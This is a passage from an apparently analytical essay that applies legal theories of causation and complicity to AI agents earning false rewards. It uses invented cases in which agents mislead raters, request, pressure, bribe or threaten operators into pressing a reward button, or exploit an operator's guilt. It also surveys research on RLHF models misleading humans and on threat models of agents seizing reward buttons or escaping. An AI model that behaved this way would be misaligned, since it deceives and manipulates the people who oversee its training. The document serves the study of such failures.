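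His two ideas can conflict. Suppose the raters in an office approve almost anything that arrives at five o'clock on a Friday. Submitting work then puts almost no pressure on them, which suggests that the approvals are their own. But the approvals are also entirely predictable, which suggests that the causal chain from the agent's act is intact. *Novus Actus and Beyond* settles such cases by asking whether the first actor knowingly exploited the weakness. An agent that submitted at five because it had just finished would then have very little share in a false approval, while an agent that finished on Wednesday and held the work back until Friday at five would have a good deal more.

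### The acid attack and the Belgian doctors

*Wallace* is a severe test of this view because several free decisions came between a woman's attack and her victim's death. She poured acid over her sleeping former lover, wanting to disfigure him so badly that nobody else would want him. After six months in a medically induced coma he woke to constant pain, and of the people in his old life only his father could bear to visit. He moved to a hospital in Belgium, his home country, and asked for euthanasia. Doctors there had to be satisfied that he was of sound mind, that his request was voluntary and lasting, and that nothing could relieve his suffering. They then gave him a lethal injection.

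The attacker's lawyers argued that the doctors had broken the chain of causation, and that the man's own request had too, since such a request is valid only if the patient is of sound mind. This is a good argument by Hart and Honoré's formula, because the safeguards in Belgian law are close to a checklist for a free, deliberate and informed decision.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* focuses instead on what it took to make him want to die. If someone prone to depression sought death after a small misfortune, most of the explanation would lie in that person. This man had held out until he had no hope left, so the trigger was very severe, and the decision to die was his attacker's as well as his own.

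The doctors are a harder case, because nobody had pushed them. Simester and Sullivan pointed out that the doctor who gave the injection had no obligation to do so and acted calmly, most likely out of compassion. *Novus Actus and Beyond* replies that if a rape victim becomes pregnant and has an abortion, the rapist is responsible for her needing one, even though the doctor could have refused on grounds of conscience. The Belgian doctors were likewise providing a proper medical service in a situation the attacker had created.

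Suppose an agent whose work is full of faults disables the only machine that could test it. Company policy is to give the standard reward whenever nobody can run the tests. The employee who enters this false reward knows what has happened and applies the policy correctly. Her act is free, deliberate and informed, but it would be strange to say that it relieves the agent of responsibility.

The jury in *Wallace* did not find the woman guilty of murder, and the judge gave her a life sentence with a minimum of twelve years for the lesser offence. *Novus Actus and Beyond* calls the case as clear as any on Feinberg's approach. The verdict is weak evidence against that approach, because the jurors had to answer a question about foreseeability, and a death can be hard to foresee on the night of an attack even though the attack is overwhelmingly the reason for it.

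A better objection is that she aimed to disfigure him, not to kill him. *Novus Actus and Beyond* still applies Feinberg's phrase about intentional triggering to her, because she meant to ruin his life and that ruin led to his decision. This is reasonable, but it shows that judging how well an aim matches an outcome can take as much interpretation as judging whether a decision was free. An agent that tries to exhaust an operator so that the operator stops checking its work may likewise not be aiming at any particular false reward.

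### Why an aim should count

Lawyers have an adage that intended consequences are never too remote, as in the case of the mother and the laudanum. *Novus Actus and Beyond* defends it on the ground that people who aim at a harm already have every reason to stop and are, in a sense, responsible for their own luck.

The obvious counterexample is a man who hopes to inherit from his uncle and suggests a holiday cruise in the hope that the ship will sink, which it does. *Novus Actus and Beyond* answers that nobody could seriously regard the suggestion as part of a project to bring about the uncle's death. Similarly, if the agent at the independent press had sent its routine log message while hoping that the operator would falsify the record, that hope would add little to the agent's share. But if the agent had worked out which evenings the operator worried about the week's figures and timed its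 messages to match, it would have had a project to get the record falsified.

*Novus Actus and Beyond* also restricts the argument to outcomes that the law forbids people to bring about, since otherwise the aim gives them no reason to stop. This helps with the honest summary. The agent that writes it also aims to win approval, but nothing is wrong with winning approval for finished work, so its aim doesn't count against it. The restriction relies on the intended standard, as the repaired version of Hart and Honoré's rule did.

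It is doubtful whether an AI agent has reasons in the sense this argument needs, or whether fairness to it is at stake. A developer has a more practical reason to care about an agent's aims. *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility* (Murray and Lombrozo, 2017) uses a contrast from William James. If a wall keeps Romeo from Juliet, he will find a way round it, whereas iron filings blocked from reaching a magnet will stay where they are. An agent that aims at approval will look for another way to get it when the developer closes one off. If an agent merely has a habit that happens to win approval, correcting the habit may be enough.

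### What an agent can be said to aim at

People usually explain someone's aims by what that person wanted and believed, but it is disputed whether an AI system wants or believes anything. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) defines intention by an agent's choices instead. An agent intended to cause an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to cause the outcome too. In one of the paper's examples, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car. If the money were coming anyway, he would have no reason to light the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were certain to burn anyway, he would still want to light the fire, so he did not intend to destroy the car, even though he knew the fire would destroy it.

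The misleading summary makes a good worked example. Suppose again that 60 of 100 raters approve after the misleading summary and 10, who would approve either, after an accurate one, so that the expected rewards are 0.6 and 0.1. Next, guarantee the approval of the 50 raters whom only the misleading summary would win over. The accurate summary now earns

(10 + 50) / 100 = 0.6,

which is as much as the misleading one, so the agent no longer gains by misleading anyone. If the guarantee covered only 49 of them, the accurate summary would earn 0.59 and misleading would still pay. The definition requires the smallest set of guarantees that does the job, and here that is the 50 approvals.

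So the agent intended those 50 approvals but not the other 10, which it would have received anyway. The intended share is 50 out of 60, or about 0.83, the same as the probability of necessity for these figures. This match is expected because Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intentionally cause an outcome only if its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in the agent's own model.

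The same test shows which other consequences the agent intended. If every rater were certain to believe that all the tests had passed, whatever the summary said, the accurate summary would earn as much reward as the misleading one. The agent therefore intended the false belief as a means to approval. If customers later lose data because of the untested fault, that loss is a side effect for this agent, like Alice's car, because guaranteeing it would not make the accurate summary any more rewarding. An agent that writes an honest summary also intends the rater to form a belief, but a true one.

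Ward and colleagues adapted their definition of intention from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). In that paper, an agent intends to bring about an outcome if it intends to influence the relevant variable and the outcome is the best of those possible given how the agent behaves. Ward and colleagues object with the example of a program that recommends videos and is rewarded for viewing time. Sometimes a user falls asleep with the app running, which earns the program the most reward possible. The older definition implies that the program intends the sleeping user's viewing, which it cannot affect, and does not intend the ordinary viewing that its recommendations produce.

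Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner keep intention separate from blameworthiness. They note that what the psychologist Bernard Weiner calls blame corresponds roughly to the two together. On the graded view, the agent's share likewise depends on two things, how hard it pushed and what it aimed at. An agent that sincerely misreads a test log, and so convinces every rater that faulty work is sound, has pushed very hard without aiming at a false belief. An agent that adds a little flattery in the hope of getting a fault past one susceptible rater has aimed at a false belief but barely pushed. Feinberg doesn't say how to weigh push against aim, and a developer may not need to, since the first agent has to learn to read logs and the second has to stop flattering.

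### Testing for an aim

Under this definition, what an agent intends depends on how it models its situation. In an example Ward and colleagues take from the philosophical literature, Louis is driving to his uncle's house to kill him when he loses control of the car from nerves and runs over a pedestrian, who turns out to be his uncle. Louis wanted his uncle dead, but he did not intend this death. Similarly, if an agent's model implied that raters never read summaries, the agent could not have left out the failed test to win approval, even if the omission did win approval.

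An AI system's model of its situation is hard to read, so Ward and colleagues also propose testing whether the agent acts differently when the outcome is guaranteed. They apply this test to agents that other researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin. One agent had trained on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When researchers put a coin directly in front of it, the agent still went to the end of the level, so it had not been aiming at the coin. Another agent, trained with coins in many places, did change course.

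Ward and colleagues ran similar checks on GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. They instructed it to get a user to say "banana". It hinted at yellow fruit until the user mentioned a banana, and then stopped. When the user mentioned an apple instead, it kept hinting. A developer could check a summary in the same way, by telling the agent that the work will be approved whatever it writes. If the agent then names the failed test, it had probably left the failure out to win approval. The developer should also try an irrelevant remark, such as that the office is closed tomorrow, to check that the agent doesn't change its summary whenever the instructions change.

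One of Ward and colleagues' results shows how such a check can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4 into English, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. A naive reading of the test is that the model was aiming to teach the user to make explosives, since it refused once the user claimed to know how. Ward and colleagues suggest instead that the model may not have recognised the instructions until the user named the explosive, or that naming it may have made the model give more weight to avoiding harm. Telling an agent that its reward is certain might likewise make it more careful, because the remark sounds like part of an inspection.

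Suppose the agent passes the check and still leaves out failures when approval is guaranteed. It may have picked up the style in training, where such summaries scored better, and kept it where it no longer affects approval. By this definition the agent wasn't aiming at approval, so the graded view would reduce its share. But the 50 raters were still misled, and the developer seems to have just as much reason to correct the summaries.

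### A planned famine and an accidental one

Hart and Honoré were trying to describe the everyday notion of cause, so it matters whether ordinary people see a broken causal chain in the same cases. In an experiment in *Manipulating morality* (Phillips and Shaw, 2015), 78 people read about industrial workers who raid a village during a food shortage, stealing food and killing people. In one version the government had destroyed farm machinery and food stores on purpose so that the workers would attack, and in the other it had destroyed them by accident. The workers knew nothing about any plan, and their situation was the same in both versions.

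Participants rated their agreement that each party should be blamed, with higher numbers meaning more agreement. Blame for the workers averaged 5.32 when the famine was accidental and 4.35 when the government had planned it, while blame for the government rose from 5.05 to 6.27. In a follow-up with 334 people, the government always planned an attack, but the workers raided either the village it had in mind or a different one. Blame for the government hardly changed, while the workers received slightly less blame when they happened to attack the intended village (3.89 against 4.27).

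Phillips and Shaw's third study, with 123 people, tested whether the government seemed to be controlling the workers. Participants rated the workers' blame, then their agreement with three causal statements, such as "The government made the workers attack the village". Agreement averaged 5.02 for the planned famine and 3.98 for the accidental one. The plan lowered blame for the workers by about 0.85 points, or about 0.58 after adjusting for the causal ratings. In two further studies with four different stories, the causal ratings again explained part of the shift in blame, but ratings of how badly the manipulator had behaved did not.

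This kind of analysis cannot prove that the causal judgement came first. People who had already decided to excuse the workers may have justified it by agreeing that the government made them do it. Phillips and Shaw tested that reverse explanation in the third study and did not find a significant effect, but the result was close to significance. The shift in blame is secure, because they found it in every study. It does not fit easily with Lord Leggatt's remark in the *Field* appeal that nobody supposes intentions to cause events in the physical world. The government's plan made nobody hungrier, yet readers were more willing to say that the government made the workers attack.

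### A tourist, a businessman and a cup of coffee

Murray and Lombrozo wanted to know which features of manipulation excuse the person manipulated. They ran seven experiments with 480 people each, using six stories in which a chain of events ends in a death. In one story, a tourist at the top of a Manhattan skyscraper drops something into a businessman's coffee, and the businessman jumps up and knocks over the table, which sends a man called Cedric backwards onto his head. Participants rated the tourist and the businessman from 1 to 7 for causation, blame, free will and moral responsibility, and Murray and Lombrozo averaged these into one score.

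Each experiment after the first changed one thing about the tourist. The businessman's score did not differ significantly according to whether a human or a pigeon had dropped the object, whether a human had dropped it deliberately, or whether the tourist foresaw that the businessman would jump. It fell modestly if the tourist intended him to jump. When the businessman meant to kill Cedric, his score also fell, from 5.44 to 4.87, if the tourist intended Cedric's death too.

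By far the largest drop came from bypassing, which here meant influencing the businessman without going through his normal reasoning. In the comparison version, the tourist dropped a nut, knowing that the businessman would rather kill Cedric than let the coffee scald him. In the bypassing version, he dropped a pill that made the businessman desperate to kill somebody. The businessman's average fell from 5.42 to 3.63, below the midpoint of 4.

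Murray and Lombrozo also found that people tended to rate the tourist as less responsible if the businessman meant to kill Cedric, although the businessman's intention could not have influenced what the tourist had already done. So when a manipulator's intention lowers the responsibility rating of the person they manipulate, part of the effect may come from having two people with overlapping plans in the same story. The tourist's conduct affected the businessman's rating significantly more than the reverse only in the experiments with bypassing.

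Their tables also bear on whether the causal chain broke. In the version where the tourist wanted only to fluster the businessman, and the businessman chose to kill, the businessman was close to Hart and Honoré's second person, who exploits what the first has done. People still rated the tourist at 4.95 for causing the death, against 5.70 for the businessman, averaged across the six stories. When the tourist used the drug, the businessman still scored 4.57 for causing the death but only 2.78 for free will. Participants seem to have been willing to say that somebody caused an outcome without acting freely, or that two people caused it.

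None of the five cases bypasses a person's reasoning in this way. A misled rater reasons normally from a false premise, and a threatened operator reasons clearly about the missing file. The drug's large effect is therefore a poor guide to how people would judge either of them, and the modest effects of the tourist's intentions are probably a better guide.

### Instigators, executors and biased judges

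Cheung, Qiao and Lagnado (2024), in *Attribution of Responsibility Between Agents in a Causal Chain of Events*, used a story loosely based on a real English murder case. Adam instructs Ben, a hired attacker, to attack Veronica, and she dies. Ninety people rated each man's causal responsibility from 0 to 100. When they could rate freely, Adam averaged 75.0 and Ben 89.9. These averages total far more than 100, so people were not dividing a fixed quantity between the men. Cheung and colleagues rescaled these ratings to shares and combined them with ratings that had to total 100. Adam's share was then 41.6 and Ben's 58.4.

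A second study added a later event. In one version, Veronica survived the attack with a damaged leg but later died when the leg made her fall downstairs. Ratings of causal responsibility fell for both men but stayed above 75. In a third study with 136 people, Adam asked Ben to kill Veronica or only to "rough up" the victim. Adam's rating was 88.9 when he wanted her dead, about the same as Ben's, and 80.3 when he didn't, well below Ben's 95.4. Whether Ben meant to kill her made no difference to how people compared the two men. Cheung and colleagues conclude that later causes that are hard to foresee "weaken, but do not break" the causal chain.

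The numbers support them but do not refute Hart and Honoré, whose rule never relieved people acting together of responsibility. Adam and Ben had met to plan the attack. An operator who presses a button for private reasons isn't acting together with the agent, so the case of the tourist who only wanted to fluster somebody is a better comparison.

People also seem to care whether the later person did their job properly. *Mediators or Alternative Explanations* (Nagel and Stephan, 2015) described a funfair ride where a red light came on for heavier passengers, telling them to get off. Participants rated how appropriate it was to say that a passenger's weight was crucial for the light, then learned how the light worked. Weight remained a good explanation if a scale in the seat controlled the light, or if an operator switched it on to keep people safe. Participants thought weight a much poorer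 explanation if the operator disliked heavy people and enjoyed embarrassing them. They rated it about as poor as when a central computer had switched on the light because of irregularities in the electricity supply, and the match with weight was a coincidence.

A rater who checks finished work and then approves it is like the careful operator, and on this evidence people would still explain the reward by the work. The operator in the independent press, who wants the week's figures to look better, is like the operator with a grudge, whom people treat as the explanation. This pattern fits Moore's condition, that an intervening act must be highly culpable, better than it fits the words "free, deliberate and informed", because those words describe both operators equally well. However, Nagel and Stephan asked about a passenger's weight, not about anything the passenger did, so their result is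 only indirect evidence about agents that act.

### When an AI acts first

In most of these stories both parties are human. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, told people in Britain and the United States about a human and an AI system that together hack hundreds of bank accounts. Sometimes the human told the AI to hack the bank, and sometimes the human asked only for money and the AI chose to get it by hacking. The researchers also swapped the roles, so that the AI gave the instruction and a human carried it out. The table compares participants' average ratings of how much each party caused the harm with those from Cheung and colleagues' first study, all on a scale from 0 to 100.

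| Who did what | Study | Person or AI that acted first | Person or AI that acted last |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human tells human to attack | Cheung and colleagues | 75 | 90 |
| Human tells AI to hack | Carro and Lagnado | 82 | 62 |
| AI tells human to hack | Carro and Lagnado | about 56 | about 84 |
| Human asks AI for money, AI chooses hacking | Carro and Lagnado | 51 | 80 |
| AI asks human for money, human chooses hacking | Carro and Lagnado | about 26 | about 92 |

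An AI that told a human to commit the crime scored about 56, much less than a human who told an AI to do the same, but well above zero. An AI that asked only for money scored about 26 when the human came up with the hacking. Of these results, this one comes closest to a broken chain, and its story most resembles the independent press, where an agent does something innocent and a person decides on the wrongdoing.

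Carro and Lagnado suggest that people see the AI as having less autonomy than the human. A human can refuse an order, so one who obeys seems to share the intention behind the crime, whereas an AI that obeys looks more like a tool. This could explain why participants rated the human higher in both stories where one party told the other to hack. When only one party intended the crime, participants rated that party higher, whether it was the human or the AI.

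They also added the company that had built the AI to the versions where a human user makes the request. The company had either ignored a security test or never run one. Participants rated the company as highly causal, though it was furthest from the crime, and lowered their ratings of the user but not of the AI. People judging a false reward might similarly focus on the developer who gave the agent access to the operator, rather than on the agent or the operator.

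### What such ratings can settle

These results count against the all-or-nothing version of Hart and Honoré's view, at least as an account of everyday judgement. People still rate the earlier party as a cause after somebody else has made a deliberate choice, and they adjust the rating according to what each party intended. The results also show that intentions and culpable conduct matter a great deal, as Hart and Honoré thought, and a plain dependence view accounts for neither. This is not a problem for defenders of the dependence view, because they never claimed to describe how people talk.

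Some people may think that an intervening choice broke the causal chain even if the average score doesn't show it. A score of 56 might mean that most people put the AI somewhere in the middle, or that some thought it blameless and others thought it mainly to blame. Opinions varied widely in Carro and Lagnado's first study, where the average score for a user who had asked an AI for money was 42, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 33. Adam's average of 75 is high enough that only a minority could have thought Ben's choice relieved him of responsibility.

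People's ratings also change when only the description of the AI does. In another study, Carro and Lagnado told people that the AI consisted of a language model that planned the hacking and a tool that carried it out. The user made the same request for money, but the user's causal rating fell from 51 to 25. Beebee complained that nobody can count the events in a causal chain, and in this study the count affected the ratings. A developer who asked a panel to judge a false reward could get a different answer by listing the agent's components separately.

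The experiments leave out the hardest part of a developer's problem. In most of the stories, readers are told what each party did and why, and none of the stories concerns an AI agent's reward. Before judging each party's share, someone looking at a log has to find out what the agent was aiming at and what would have happened without its message, using tests like the one Ward and colleagues propose and comparisons between groups of raters.

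The agent's share also does not determine how large a correction should be. Suppose a false reward is worth 1, and a developer who takes the agent's share to be 56% removes only that much of it. The agent keeps 0.44 for a message it should not have sent, and training makes such messages more frequent. The developer has to remove the whole reward, because it is false whoever caused it. The agent's share matters for what the developer does beyond that, such as adding a penalty or also retraining the operator.

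## The operator who knows the reward is undeserved and presses because the agent asked

In the requested press, the operator knows the task is unfinished and gives the reward only because the agent asks for it. The agent has not misled or pressured anyone, so the manipulation exception cannot apply. The verdict therefore depends on how to judge a free choice that someone else prompted, and the main views disagree about this case more sharply than about any of the other four.

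### Four verdicts on the same press

Under Hart and Honoré's rule, the operator's press breaks the causal chain, so the agent did not cause the false reward. The operator knew the state of the work, had time to think, and would have lost nothing by refusing. Hart and Honoré would say that the operator acted in consequence of the request, as people do when they take advice.

*Kennedy*, the case of the prepared syringe, supports this less strongly than it seems to, because it is an easier case than the requested press. Bosque asked for something to make him sleep, so the wish was his and Kennedy provided only the means. In the requested press, the wish comes from the agent and the operator controls the means.

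Under the conditions that Moore collects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a later actor breaks the causal chain only by acting "independently of any motive" that the first actor supplied. An operator who pressed because the agent asked did not do so, and the agent therefore caused the false reward even though the operator chose freely. The agent supplied the motive even if the operator already wished to be obliging, because every request or bribe works on some wish that the other person already has. If that earlier wish made the motive the operator's own, nobody could ever supply a motive to anyone. A more sensible test is to ask the operator why they pressed and see whether they mention the request.

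The but-for test finds causation at once, since by assumption there would have been no press without the request.

Under Feinberg's approach, the agent's share of the responsibility varies by case. A bare request is about the weakest form of influence, so if 4 operators in 100 give in to one, the agent's share is small. The agent still bears some responsibility because it clearly intends the operator to press. If an operator who had refused such requests for months gave in to this one, something about this request probably made the difference, and the agent's share would be larger.

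### From a bare request to a known weakness

The agent might truthfully add that the one failing test depends on a server another team has switched off, and that the next job cannot start until this one closes. If 30 operators in 100 then press instead of 4, the agent's share grows on Feinberg's approach, because the reason persuaded people whom the bare request did not. Hart and Honoré's verdict stays the same, and the operator's decision is if anything more deliberate. The larger share doesn't mean the agent behaved worse, since giving good reasons is a respectable way to influence people. The reward is still false because the standard requires every test to pass, but a developer might want to review the standard before correcting the agent.

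Hart and Honoré differ most clearly from Moore's conditions when the agent offers a bribe. If the agent offers to write the operator's monthly report in exchange for the press, Hart and Honoré still say that the agent did not cause the press, even though the operator's motive plainly came from the agent. In *Finis for Novus Actus?*, Williams notes that tort law, which covers civil wrongs such as negligence, differs from criminal law here. If one person instigates another to commit a tort, both count as causing the result. He explains that tort law is preoccupied with compensating victims, while criminal law is much more concerned with morality. A developer who wants to repair a training record probably has aims closer to those of a civil court. On Feinberg's approach, the size of the bribe matters, because an offer that almost any operator would accept exerts a strong pull.

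Hart and Honoré's rule treats a true appeal to pity like any other reason and a false one as manipulation, which is an exception to the rule, but some appeals can't be checked. If the agent writes that going without the reward is painful for it, nobody can tell at present whether that is true. So nobody can tell whether the operator was informed, which Hart and Honoré's verdict depends on. Moore's conditions and the but-for test avoid the problem, because the message caused the pity whether or not the message was true.

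Hart and Honoré's verdict eventually changes if the agent keeps asking, because repeated requests turn into pressure, though not at any fixed number. An operator who can silence the agent with one click is still choosing freely at the fortieth request, but an operator who needs the same channel for urgent alerts may not be. The verdict under Moore's conditions stays the same, because the operator's wish to make the requests stop is a motive that the agent supplied.

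The but-for test is awkward to apply to repeated requests. Suppose the operator gives in at the fortieth request, and the agent would have kept asking until it succeeded. If we remove any one of the forty, the agent sends another and the reward arrives a few minutes later. No single request is a but-for cause, though the forty together are. A developer who penalises only the message that seems to have persuaded the operator will miss the agent's habit of asking again after a refusal.

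Finally, the agent might wait until the operator has just lost their temper with it and then ask once, politely, because its records show that this operator always gives way out of guilt. Hart and Honoré's verdict is the same as for the bare request, since the operator knows everything relevant and one polite message puts nobody under stress. Williams was firm about such cases, and wrote that American court decisions awarding smokers damages against tobacco companies for their addiction had "transgressed the bounds of reason".

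On Feinberg's approach, the agent's share is now substantial because it knowingly exploited a weakness, although the pull on the operator is still light. Moore's motive condition works badly here. The operator might say they pressed because they felt guilty about shouting, a motive the agent found but did not create. The causal chain would then break in the variant where the agent was most calculating.

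### Answering for somebody else's free act

An agent that did not cause a false reward may still be responsible for it. Hart and Honoré's rule does not relieve people of responsibility when they act together, and an operator who grants an agent's request comes close to acting together with the agent. Criminal law deals with such pairs through the law of complicity, under which a person who intentionally helps or encourages a crime (the accomplice) is guilty of it along with the person who commits it (the principal).

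The conventional explanation for why accomplices need separate rules is that the principal's free choice breaks the causal chain between the accomplice's act and the crime. Capps traces this explanation to a 1985 article by the law professor Sanford Kadish, and points out that somebody who programs a drone to take a wallet commits theft, even though the drone takes it. An agent that got a script to issue a false reward would be like the drone's programmer, while an agent that asked an operator to issue one would be like somebody who encouraged another person to steal the wallet.

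Accomplices must normally act intentionally, although recklessness is often enough to convict people who cause harm themselves. In *Reckless Complicity*, Kadish (1997) gives the example of a bedridden employee who tells a known burglar the combination of his employer's safe so that the burglar can fetch some papers for him. The employee realises that the burglar may come back to steal, and the burglar does. The employee is reckless but does not intend to help with a burglary, so he is not an accomplice to it.

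Kadish considers three reasons for requiring intention. An accomplice should be about as culpable as the crime requires, people should be able to go about lawful business without worrying what others will do as a result, and an individualist ethic holds that people are not responsible for what others do. He concludes that the real reason is the individualist ethic, which he calls deeply ingrained but "normatively problematic".

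The requirement of intention separates two of the five cases. The agent in the requested press meant the operator to press, but the agent in the independent press only reported that it had saved its log, so it was not an accomplice.

Courts sometimes relax the requirement when two people are already committing a crime together. In a Californian case that Kadish criticises, Luparello told his men to get information from somebody "at any cost". They failed, and one of them shot the victim dead. The court upheld Luparello's conviction for first-degree murder. The same question would arise if one agent told another to get the operator's approval at any cost, and the second agent used threats.

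Many writers hold that accomplices are causes. Gardner (2007), in *Complicity and Causality*, argues that somebody who pays a hired killer causes the death through the killer. The killer could have a change of heart, but in causal terms that is like the wind changing after somebody has thrown a ball. The payer still does not kill, because nobody can kill through another killer. On this account, principals and accomplices both make a difference to the world, and accomplices do so by affecting what principals do. The operator, then, pressed the button and the agent did not, but the agent caused the false reward through the operator. A developer can accept both statements without discounting the operator's decision.

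*Novus Actus and Beyond* takes a similar position. It treats the rules on accomplices as specifying and limiting responsibility in particular situations, not as a substitute for a missing causal link. Blomberg, in *How to be morally responsible for another's free intentional action*, argues that a person who causes somebody else's free act by intentionally creating the conditions for it can be fully blameworthy for it, though not necessarily the only one to blame.

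A causal account of complicity is hardest to apply when the help was unnecessary. Gardner imagines lending tools to a burglar who would have got in without them. Under English law, the lender is still an accomplice if the tools actually helped, so an accomplice's contribution need not pass the but-for test. Likewise, an agent could be an accomplice if it encouraged an operator who had already decided to falsify the record and would have pressed anyway.

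### Whether "procured" is a better finding than "caused"

A developer could record that the agent procured the false reward. In Gardner's usage, to procure a wrong is to bring it about that somebody else commits a wrong they would not otherwise have committed. The finding therefore includes the result of the but-for test, and adds that the operator made the decision and that it was wrong. If the developer also follows Kadish's account of complicity, the finding implies that the agent intended the operator to press.

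Requiring a wrong by the operator solves a problem with both Hart and Honoré's rule and the plain but-for test. A rater who approves finished work after reading an honest summary does nothing wrong, so the agent has no wrong to procure. An operator who knowingly rewards unfinished work does act wrongly. A rater deceived by a misleading summary makes an innocent mistake, and it is simpler to say that the agent caused the false reward than that it procured a wrong. Williams treats the mother in the laudanum case the same way. He denies that she assisted the small boy who gave the fatal dose, because an accomplice must know that the other person means to commit the crime.

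The finding depends on the operator having a duty to apply the standard. If a hobbyist owns both the agent and the button, and rewards an unfinished task because the agent asked nicely, nobody has done wrong, but the agent will still learn to ask nicely instead of finishing its work. The finding also requires evidence of the agent's intention. A developer could look for this with the test that Ward and colleagues propose, by telling the agent that the reward will arrive regardless and seeing whether it still asks. The finding does not settle how to treat each party. According to the encyclopedia entry *Accomplices*, principals and their helpers share punishment equally, but an operator who falsifies records and an agent that asks for favours need different remedies.

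"Procured" still describes the requested press better than "caused" does, because it implies that the developer has two parties to correct. "Caused" is more useful for predicting how many false rewards would disappear if the agent stopped asking. If Gardner is right, procuring is one way of causing, so the developer can record both.

### Agents that want somebody to press the button

In *Reward button alignment*, Steven Byrnes (2025) imagines programmers who connect the reward function of a future human-level system to a button on a wall, press it a few times, and then promise to press it in return for useful work. Byrnes compares the button to an addictive drug and calls the plan terrible, but thinks it would work for a while. For example, the programmers could give the agent $100,000 and promise to press the button one year after they had withdrawn $1 billion from the same account, using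 the year to check for crimes. Byrnes expects the agent to do the work until it can get the press more easily by manipulating the person or seizing the button. Byrnes also warns that an agent asked for a plan to make AI safe might produce one that is convincing but does not work.

In a reply to readers of *Reward button alignment*, Byrnes distinguishes wanting a person to press the button from wanting reward itself. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* describes a 1954 experiment in which researchers raised rats' reward directly by putting an electrode into the pleasure centre of their brains. Byrnes says that wanting somebody to press a button is no more like this than wanting to eat when hungry is. The kind of agent Byrnes describes aims to get a person to press the button, so "procure" fits its behaviour well, and it would have a motive to try everything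 from a polite request to a bribe.

Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter make a different argument in The Decoder, in an article about a paper they wrote with Michael Osborne. They imagine a box that displays a number between 0 and 1 for how good the world is. An agent sees the number through a camera and tries to make it as high as possible. Everything the agent has experienced fits two hypotheses, that reward matches the number on the box and that it matches the number the camera sees. A sufficiently advanced agent would test them if it could do so easily, for instance by holding a piece of paper with another number in front of the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, and the agent would then try to maximize the number the camera sees. Cohen and Hutter think it would eventually compete with people for all the energy on Earth to protect its camera.

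The requested press is much the same experiment with an operator in place of the box. As long as operators reward only finished work, the agent cannot tell whether reward depends on the work or on the press. Asking for a press on unfinished work takes almost no effort, and if the operator agrees, the agent learns that reward depends on the press. Cohen and Hutter are concerned with agents that plan far better than an agent must to ask for its reward, but ordinary training would teach the same lesson more slowly, by making such requests more frequent. An operator who presses out of kindness may therefore do more damage than the one false entry in the record.

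Developers could hide the button press from the agent. In a variant that Byrnes discusses, the programmers pause the agent after it sends an email, score the email, and restart the agent with the reward already delivered. Because the agent never sees anyone press a button, it has no obvious press to ask for. Byrnes still thinks this is a bad plan because he expects the agent to try to get a copy of itself onto the internet.

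Another approach would make asking expensive. Byrnes quotes a 2014 proposal by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which the agent receives secret number keys that it values, and its operators destroy the remaining keys if it tries to seize them. The first key provides 99% of the most the agent could ever gain, the next provides 99% of what is left, and so on. Bostrom writes that the agent would always cooperate if misbehaving carried at least a 2% risk of losing the next key and cooperating carried a risk below 1%. His figures work if losing one key means losing the rest. Cooperation then yields more than

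0.99 × 0.99 = 0.9801

of what is at stake from the next key alone, while misbehaving yields at most 0.98 even if everything else goes the agent's way.

A company could adapt this by cancelling an agent's next earned reward whenever it asks for an unearned one. But someone has to notice the request, and an operator who has just granted it has little reason to report it.

### The five cases side by side

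The table shows whether the agent caused its reward in each case or, for Feinberg's approach, how large its causal share was. It uses the repaired version of Hart and Honoré's rule, in which only a wrongful or exploitative act breaks the causal chain. This version and Moore's conditions give different results only for the requested press.

| Case | Hart and Honoré's rule | Moore's conditions | But-for test | Feinberg's approach |
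|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest summary | Yes: the rater did nothing wrong | Yes: the rater was not culpable | Yes | Large: most raters would approve |
| Misleading summary | Yes: the approval was uninformed | Yes: the rater was negligent at most | Yes | Large if the omission would win over most raters |
| Requested press | No: the press was free and informed | Yes: the agent supplied the motive | Yes | Small for a bare request, larger for a hard pull or an exploited weakness |
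| Threatened press | Yes: the press was not free | Yes: the agent coerced the operator | Yes | Depends on how much the file matters |
| Independent press | No: the operator acted freely for private reasons | No: the motive was the operator's own | Unknown | Very small, unless the agent timed its message to prompt the press |

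## Whether approvals of AI output are free and informed

The five invented cases stipulate what each rater or operator knew. With real people, someone has to find this out, and the verdicts depend on the answer. Hart and Honoré's rule depends on whether raters knew what they were approving. Moore's conditions also depend on whether those who didn't know could have found out, because a negligent approval leaves the causal chain intact while a reckless one may break it. Applying the but-for test or Feinberg's approach requires an estimate of how many people would have decided differently.

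### Wrong answers before and after training

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, asked people to judge the work of language models before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback. In one task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers judged its answers. They had the passage and three minutes per question. In the other task, the model wrote a program. Ten students who knew Python had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own tests. Both groups earned more for correct verdicts, and nobody told them which version of the model had done the work.

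After the model's training, people approved 6 to 14 percentage points more of its work, although the work was correct hardly more often. The table covers only the questions and programs that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Task and source of the training reward | Wrong work approved before training | Wrong work approved after training | Smallest share of later approvals that depended on the training |
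|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward based on people's verdicts on similar arguments | 41.0% | 65.1% | 37% |
| Questions, reward based on users' general preferences between chatbots | 46.7% | 70.2% | 33% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% | 38% |

The last column divides the rise in approvals by the later approval rate. This is again the probability of necessity, this time replacing the trained model's wrong answer with the earlier model's. At least a third of the later approvals therefore depended on how the trained model presented its mistakes.

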